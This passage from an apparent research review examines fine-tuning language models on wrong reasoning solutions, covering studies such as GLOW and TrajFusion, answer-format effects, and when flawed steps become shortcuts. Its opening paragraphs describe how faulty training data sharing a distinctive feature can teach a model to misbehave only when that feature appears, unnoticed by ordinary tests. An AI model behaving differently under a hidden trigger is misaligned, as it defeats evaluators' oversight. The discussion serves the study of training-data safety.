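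They explain this with a simple regression. In the first set, the task and the identifying feature always occur together, so the data don't show which of them predicts the trait, and the model tends to associate the trait with the task. The clean examples show the task without the trait, which leaves the feature as the remaining explanation, so the model associates the trait with the feature more strongly. Unrelated clean data alone did not have this effect.

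Inoculation prompting, the method of asking for an unwanted behaviour during training, has the same weakness. Adding clean examples with an ordinary prompt made a model behave worse under the inoculation prompt but no worse under the ordinary one, so a test without the inoculation prompt would have missed the change.

Adding correct examples was one of the remedies for the false denials about inventions, and it worked there because the new examples had the same question format as the faulty ones. If the faulty examples share a feature that all the clean ones lack, the model can learn to misbehave only when that feature is present. Developers diluting flawed solutions with sound ones should therefore match them in format, length and source. They should also test the mixture as a whole, since Clarke and colleagues found that a set that seems harmless alone may be harmful in combination.

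## Why can copying wrong solutions help a model generalise?

Models have improved a great deal by imitating solutions with wrong answers. In one study, models that had imitated wrong mathematics solutions did much better outside mathematics than models that had imitated correct ones. These results are unexpected if bad steps in training data teach shortcuts, because imitating wrong solutions ought then to do more harm than imitating correct ones. Setlur and colleagues had earlier ruled out imitating wrong solutions for this reason.

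### Wrong mathematics solutions and general reasoning

In *Learning from Mistakes*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B solve problems from OpenMathReasoning, a large mathematics dataset. They dropped solutions longer than 8,192 tokens, checked the rest against the dataset's reference answers, and drew about 3,600 solutions whose answers matched and as many whose answers didn't. They fine-tuned five models for 20 passes on the correct solutions, the wrong ones, or both. The table gives percentage accuracy on mathematics (the average of four tests) and on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that covers subjects from law to biology and has up to ten options per question.

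| Model | Mathematics, correct | Mathematics, wrong | MMLU-Pro, untrained | MMLU-Pro, correct | MMLU-Pro, wrong | MMLU-Pro, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38.6 | 37.2 | 12.5 | 25.6 | 39.2 | 38.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.5 | 53.5 | 26.6 | 32.7 | 53.7 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68.2 | 63.8 | 35.8 | 47.2 | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.0 | 74.1 | 39.8 | 54.3 | 73.5 | 73.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7 | 20.5 | 0.5 | 23.2 | 36.2 | 36.9 |

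Qwen2.5-7B did equally well in mathematics whether it was trained on correct or wrong solutions, but its MMLU-Pro score was 21 points higher after training on wrong ones. Averaged over the five models, training on wrong solutions led to scores 12 points higher on three tests of general reasoning and 4 points higher on tests of planning and medicine.

The large effect did not appear when Tian and colleagues reversed the experiment, training on solutions to questions from MMLU, the easier predecessor of MMLU-Pro, and testing on mathematics. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 54.1% in mathematics after training on wrong solutions and 50.4% after correct ones, but 2.5 points of that difference come from a single 40-problem test, where the two versions of the model differed by four problems. Across all five models, the advantage of wrong solutions in mathematics was 2 points, and the 14-billion-parameter model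 did slightly worse with them than with correct ones. On MMLU-Pro, which is in-domain here, Qwen2.5-7B did better after correct solutions, scoring 53.2% against 45.8%.

### Diversity, slower learning and GLOW

Tian and colleagues think that wrong solutions vary more than correct ones, so a model that trains on many kinds of error would have to learn whatever stays useful across all of them. They compare each type of error to an environment in *invariant risk minimisation*, a method that trains a model in several environments and requires the same predictor to be the best one in each. But ordinary fine-tuning doesn't require this, and the training didn't use the error types, so the comparison doesn't explain why the model would learn invariant features.

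The training loss on correct solutions dropped abruptly each time a new pass over the data began, as one would expect from a model that remembers solutions it has seen before. The loss fell more smoothly on wrong solutions, and from this Tian and colleagues infer that wrong solutions were harder to fit with shortcuts.

The models trained on wrong solutions were also less certain of their next token while reasoning, with an entropy about a third higher on mathematics problems, and they wrote "maybe", "wait" and "but" more often. In one problem, x could not be zero. The model trained on correct solutions answered 0, while the one trained on wrong solutions first got 3, rejected it, and reached the right answer, 5. Changing direction like this isn't always useful, though. In *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, removing the solutions that did it most often raised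 accuracy.

The method that Tian and colleagues built on these ideas, GLOW, trains on correct and wrong solutions together and gives more weight to those that the model is learning slowly. If a solution's loss fell by Δ since the previous pass, its weight in the next update is

$$w = \alpha\,\big(1 - \sigma(\beta\Delta)\big)$$

where σ is the logistic function, and α and β are constants. With α at 1 and β at 12, a solution whose loss hasn't changed gets a weight of 0.5, and one whose loss fell by 0.1 gets 0.23. GLOW never looks at whether the answer was right. Even so, early in training, 75% to 80% of the solutions with the strongest upweighting were wrong ones. The share later approached a half.

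GLOW raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on the three general reasoning tests from 65.6% to 67.3%, and its mathematics score from 52.7% to 55.2%, compared with unweighted training on the same mixture. Training on correct solutions alone gave 51.4% on the general tests, so most of the improvement there came from adding the wrong solutions rather than from the weights. GLOW's advantage lasted through later reinforcement learning on GSM8K, after which the model scored 76.5% on MMLU, compared with 72.8% without the weights.

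Two results in the same study fit the explanation poorly. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MMLU-Pro, an unfamiliar test, rose from 30.3% after 5 passes over the correct solutions to 32.7% after 20, whereas gradual overfitting should have lowered it. When trained on the wrong solutions instead, the model already scored 44.0% after 5 passes, so any overfitting to the correct ones must have happened very early. The wrong MMLU solutions also helped much less than the wrong mathematics solutions. They should have helped more if a wide range of errors produced the benefit, because their errors were spread more evenly across the types.

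### How many of the wrong solutions were wrong?

To measure the diversity, Tian and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro assign each wrong solution to one of nine error categories. They adapted the categories from *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025), which presents 1,236 long solutions with each section labelled separately for correctness and usefulness.

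| Category | Mathematics | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation system | 2,599 | 2,024 |
| Understanding | 435 | 1,056 |
| Special cases (such as hallucination or redundancy) | 301 | 1,137 |
| Logic | 195 | 4,116 |
| All others | 130 | 364 |
| Total | 3,660 | 8,697 |

The "Evaluation system" category covers errors in grading rather than in reasoning. The prompt for Gemini, printed in the appendix, divides it into "Incorrect Ground Truth", where the dataset's reference answer is wrong, and "Correct Answer Parsing Error", where the program failed to read a correct answer. According to these labels, 71% of the "wrong" mathematics solutions were right, compared with 23% of the MMLU ones.

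The true share could be lower. Gemini had to choose exactly one label for each solution, and a long, confident argument may have led it to judge the reference answer wrong. Tian and colleagues report no human check of its labels. But even if Gemini was mistaken in half of these cases, more than a third of the solutions would have been correct.

The one wrong solution printed in full does contain a real error. A graph shows the distance Sam drove between 6 and 11 a.m., with every second grid line labelled: 0, 40, 80, 120 and 160 miles. The solution counts each grid line as 40 miles, so it reads the final distance as 320 miles instead of 160 and gives the average speed as 64 miles per hour instead of 32. The steps after the misreading are sound. The solution counts five hours, adds the hourly distances as a check, and divides the total distance by the time.

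The "wrong" set contained so many correct solutions that it isn't surprising Qwen2.5-7B learned as much mathematics from it as from the other set. But this can't by itself explain the 21-point gap on MMLU-Pro, since two sets of mostly correct solutions should lead to similar results there too. The sets must have differed in some other way.

One possible reason is that filtering out wrong answers tends to remove hard problems. When *Hint Tuning* (2026) filtered 1,000 solutions by their answers, 421 were left, and the standard deviation of their length fell from about 36,000 tokens to 8,000. A model trained on all 1,000 wrote longer solutions to harder problems, while one trained on the 421 largely didn't, though the first model also had more than twice as much data. Tian and colleagues removed the longest solutions from both sets, which should have reduced this difference, but they don't describe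 matching the problems.

### Did correct solutions teach an answer format?

The two sets may also differ in the form of the final answer. A solution entered the correct set only if a program could read its answer and match it to the reference. The other set includes answers that the program couldn't read, such as Sam's average speed, which comes at the end of an ordinary sentence. A model trained only on correct solutions might therefore learn to end every response in the same way, perhaps with a number, and then fail to give a letter when a multiple-choice test asks for one.

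Llama-3.1-8B's scores show how much the answer format can matter. Without fine-tuning, it scored 0.5% on MMLU-Pro. Guessing among ten options would give about 10%, so the low score must be mostly due to answers that the program couldn't read. Fine-tuning on any kind of solution raised the score to at least 23%, and improved reasoning can't explain all of that gain.

The same model's MMLU score seems to have fallen from 66.5% without fine-tuning to 42.0% after training on the correct mathematics solutions, but only to 62.1% after training on the wrong ones. A new habit of answering in the wrong form could easily explain the fall to 42.0%. Lost knowledge is a less plausible explanation, because a few thousand mathematics solutions would have to erase facts about history and law. However, the 66.5% is doubtful. Without fine-tuning, the model scored below 6% on all eight other tests, and its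 MMLU score matches that of the model trained on both kinds of MMLU solution to the second decimal place. One of the two matching scores may be a copying error, but that wouldn't affect the gap between 42.0% and 62.1%.

Training on wrong mathematics solutions also raised Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU-Pro score to 53.7%, about the same as training on correct MMLU solutions did (53.2%). Mathematics solutions contain almost nothing about law or biology, so the model must already have had the knowledge needed to answer questions on those subjects. Training on correct mathematics solutions somehow didn't get the model to use it.

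A fixed answer format doesn't fully explain the advantage of wrong solutions. HeadQA, the medical test, is also multiple-choice, yet the advantage there was only 0.6 points for the 14-billion-parameter model and 2.1 for the 32-billion one, compared with about 20 on MMLU-Pro. A model that had forgotten how to pick an option should have failed on both. The two tests may ask for the answer in different ways, but Tian and colleagues don't describe their prompts for them. They also don't count the unreadable answers, which would largely settle how much the format matters.

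### Learning how to reason instead of what is true

A later study, *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2026), used a similar design and found no large gap in either direction. Qwen3-4B attempted each of 3,000 mathematics problems 16 times, producing 22,222 correct solutions and 25,778 wrong ones. The researchers then fine-tuned four models on each set. On five mathematics tests, the models trained on wrong solutions reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on correct ones and improved 94.7% as much.

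| Model | Mathematics, untrained | Correct solutions | Wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 6.9 | 26.5 | 25.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 19.1 | 42.8 | 43.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1 | 39.2 | 38.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.5 | 29.2 | 26.7 |

The table shows results for the ordinary SFT loss. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5-7B scored 50.6% after training on the correct solutions and 48.7% after training on the wrong ones. Tian and colleagues had found a 21-point advantage for the wrong solutions with the same model. The new study used a different grading program, shorter solutions and 3 training passes instead of 20, so we can't tell which change removed the gap. But since the advantage disappeared under these changes, it probably wasn't caused by the answers being wrong.

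Yu and colleagues explain their results with the *behavioural hypothesis* that fine-tuning on long solutions mostly teaches a model how to organise knowledge it already has, for example by breaking a problem into parts and working through them in order. One of their wrong solutions is for a problem that asks for the product of 8/4, 12/8, 16/12 and so on up to 2008/2004. Like the correct solution, it writes out the terms and cancels nearly all of them, but it starts counting at 2 instead of 1 and gets 503/2 instead of 502. Fine-tuning on this solution still trains the model on a good method, despite the mistake.

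They tested the hypothesis in two ways. First, they evaluated models on the problems whose wrong solutions had been in the training data. A model that memorised those solutions should have done worse than before. Qwen3-4B-Base instead improved from 13.1% to 34.6%, almost as much as when it was trained on correct solutions (36.4%). However, memorising would have been difficult because each problem had about nine wrong solutions, often with different answers.

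For the second test, they trained two larger models only on problems that the models had already solved in at least seven of eight attempts. Although the models had few new answers to learn, their accuracy on new problems rose about as much as after training on randomly chosen problems. This is good evidence that new facts weren't necessary, but it doesn't show which behaviour the models learned. The models scored very low for their size before this training, so they may have improved partly by learning to finish a solution and state its answer clearly. Misra and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from their eight made-up sums with wrong answers.

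The number of different problems hardly mattered either. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 43.8% whether its correct solutions came from 500 problems with 128 attempts each or from 16,000 problems with 4 attempts each. This is some evidence against the idea that training on many correct solutions to the same problem strengthens the spurious correlations a model learns from them, at least when a different model wrote the solutions and the training is short.

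Yu and colleagues also found that giving improbable tokens less weight can hurt when the training solutions are long. Multiplying each token's loss by its probability, which had helped in earlier studies, raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 19.9% to 33.9% with solutions of about 430 tokens. With solutions of about 9,000 tokens, it lowered accuracy from 46.4% to 17.0% and doubled the length of the model's answers. In long solutions, the improbable tokens include the points where the reasoning changes direction or stops, and the model is supposed to copy these behaviours.

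### When wrong solutions are worse

In the comparison that best controls for the choice of problems, training on correct solutions worked better than training on wrong ones. Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Unearthing Gems from Stones*, fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on either 19,000 correct or 19,000 wrong solutions by DeepSeek-R1 to the same problems. The model scored 52.8% on AIME 2024 and 39.4% on AIME 2025 after training on the correct solutions, and 41.7% and 34.0% after training on the wrong ones. The developer's own instruction-tuned version scored only 10.0% and 13.3%, so the model still learned a lot from the wrong solutions.

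Yang and colleagues blame the gap on flawed steps. In one of their examples, a model adds the multiples of 7 between 100 and 200. It calculates 105 + 196 as 299 and gets 2,093. It then adds the fourteen numbers one by one, gets the correct total of 2,107, notes the conflict, and still gives 2,093 as its final answer. Copying this solution teaches a model to check its work but ignore the result. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their wrong solutions were much shorter and mostly contained isolated slips, so those solutions may have had fewer faults of this kind. When they used Qwen3-4B's long "thinking" solutions instead, the gap for the 4-billion-parameter model changed from 0.4 points in favour of the wrong solutions to 2.1 points against them.

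Models can disagree about how much of a wrong solution is sound. In another set of wrong solutions, written by a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepted steps containing 55% of the tokens. A smaller model trained to find errors accepted 32%, and only 22% were in steps that both accepted. When Yang and colleagues penalised wrong solutions in training, halving the penalty on the steps that both models accepted raised the average score on four tests from 67.4% to 68.5%. On the two AIME tests, even reversing the penalty on those steps, so that the model learned to imitate them while the rest were still penalised, worked better than penalising every step equally.

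Wrong answers may do more harm on tasks a model knows less about. In *Co-PatcheR*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to repair software faults. Removing training examples with wrong answers made the models better at finding faults, writing repairs and testing them. They compared filtered data with unfiltered data and didn't train on wrong answers alone. They suggest that a small model has seen plenty of mathematics before fine-tuning but few software repairs, so it needs correct examples to learn from. This agrees with the behavioural hypothesis, which applies only where the model already has the knowledge.

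Imitating wrong solutions harmed the models that Di and colleagues tested, possibly because those models had already gone through reinforcement learning and so already had the behaviour. Training on correct solutions can also harm such models. When Yang and colleagues applied rejection fine-tuning to a model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1, its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 70.6% to 62.9%.

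### Joining wrong and correct attempts

In *Beyond Rejection Sampling*, Deng, Tong and colleagues (2026) propose TrajFusion, which puts one or more wrong attempts and a correct one into a single training example. It inserts a stock phrase between the attempts, such as "Wait... that doesn't seem right. Let's try again." The model trains on the whole example with the SFT loss, so it imitates the wrong attempts as well as the correction.

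For each problem, a stronger model makes 16 attempts. If a share r of them are wrong, with u different wrong answers, the number of wrong attempts in the training example is

$$k = \min\big(k_{\max},\, \lfloor \alpha\, r\, u \rfloor\big)$$

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. With α at 1, a problem with 8 wrong attempts and 4 different wrong answers gets two of them. A problem with 8 identical wrong answers gets none, and the example is then the same as in rejection fine-tuning. TrajFusion picks the most common wrong answers and takes the shortest attempt that leads to each.

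With 15,000 problems, this raised Llama-3-8B's average on six mathematics tests to 34.0%, from 27.9% when it was fine-tuned on the same correct solutions alone. With 100,000 problems, the gain was between 2 and 3 points for both this model and DeepSeekMath-7B. With the same number of wrong attempts per example, Llama-3-8B scored 43.2% on MATH when the attempts had different wrong answers and 40.7% when they all had the most common one. This comparison tests the effect of diversity better than the one by Tian and colleagues because it changes little else.

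It isn't clear how much the model learned from the errors. TrajFusion's examples are longer and teach the model to make a second attempt, which could raise accuracy even if the first attempts contained nothing useful. Deng and colleagues didn't try joining two correct solutions, or leaving the wrong attempts out of the loss. *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) does leave them out, so its model reads a wrong first answer and learns to criticise and revise it, but not to write it.

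A model can also learn to reproduce the format out of habit. In one test problem, a model trained with TrajFusion had to simplify a trigonometric expression. It factorised 1 − sin²x incorrectly, reached a wrong result, wrote "Wait... that doesn't seem right. Let's try again.", and then solved the problem correctly. It may have detected the error, or it may have learned to write a failed attempt first, because training solutions to hard problems usually begin with one. On an easier equation, it reached the answer without a failed attempt. One could test these two explanations by giving the model a correct first attempt at a hard problem and checking whether it still writes the phrase.

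### Why an error need not become a shortcut

These experiments suggest that not every bad step in the training data does lasting harm. A wrong solution contains at least one error that changes the answer. If a model can learn from thousands of these and lose only a few per cent of its accuracy, then a false claim that an otherwise correct solution never uses, such as the 200 dollars in the wallet problem, should usually matter even less.

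These results don't refute the narrower claim that a bad step can become a shortcut if it recurs regularly. Slips like a wrong starting index or a misread graph differ from one solution to the next, so the model gains little from copying any particular one. Setlur and colleagues took steps that often led their model to wrong answers and inserted them into correct solutions, and these did raise the error. Tang and colleagues found a natural case when they gave a model correct software repairs and had it write reasoning that led up to each repair without mentioning it. Where the model lacked information, it invented function names that happened to fit. The repairs were all correct, but models trained on this reasoning also invented names. Of ten faults that these models could no longer repair, six went unrepaired because of invented names.

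A wrong solution can even be more coherent than a flawed positive. The solution that misreads Sam's graph goes on to divide 320 by 5 correctly. Each step follows from the one before, so a model that copies it learns valid connections between steps. In the wallet solution, the correct halving comes after a claim that contradicts it, so a model that copies it learns an invalid connection. This might explain why wrong solutions do so little damage, though nobody seems to have tested it.

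If the answer format caused the poor MMLU-Pro scores, the model in the experiment by Tian and colleagues would have learned a shortcut from correct solutions. The filter would have made the answers more uniform, and the model would have learned that format along with the mathematics. The shortcut would then come from a feature of the whole dataset rather than from a bad step.

None of these studies tracked whether a particular bad step became more or less common, so a model could have picked up several shortcuts while its accuracy rose. Tian, Yu, Yang and their colleagues fine-tuned models on only wrong solutions, which were written by another model that usually reasoned in a way the trained model had yet to learn. A model that imitated its own wrong solutions in full would reinforce its mistakes without learning a new way of reasoning.
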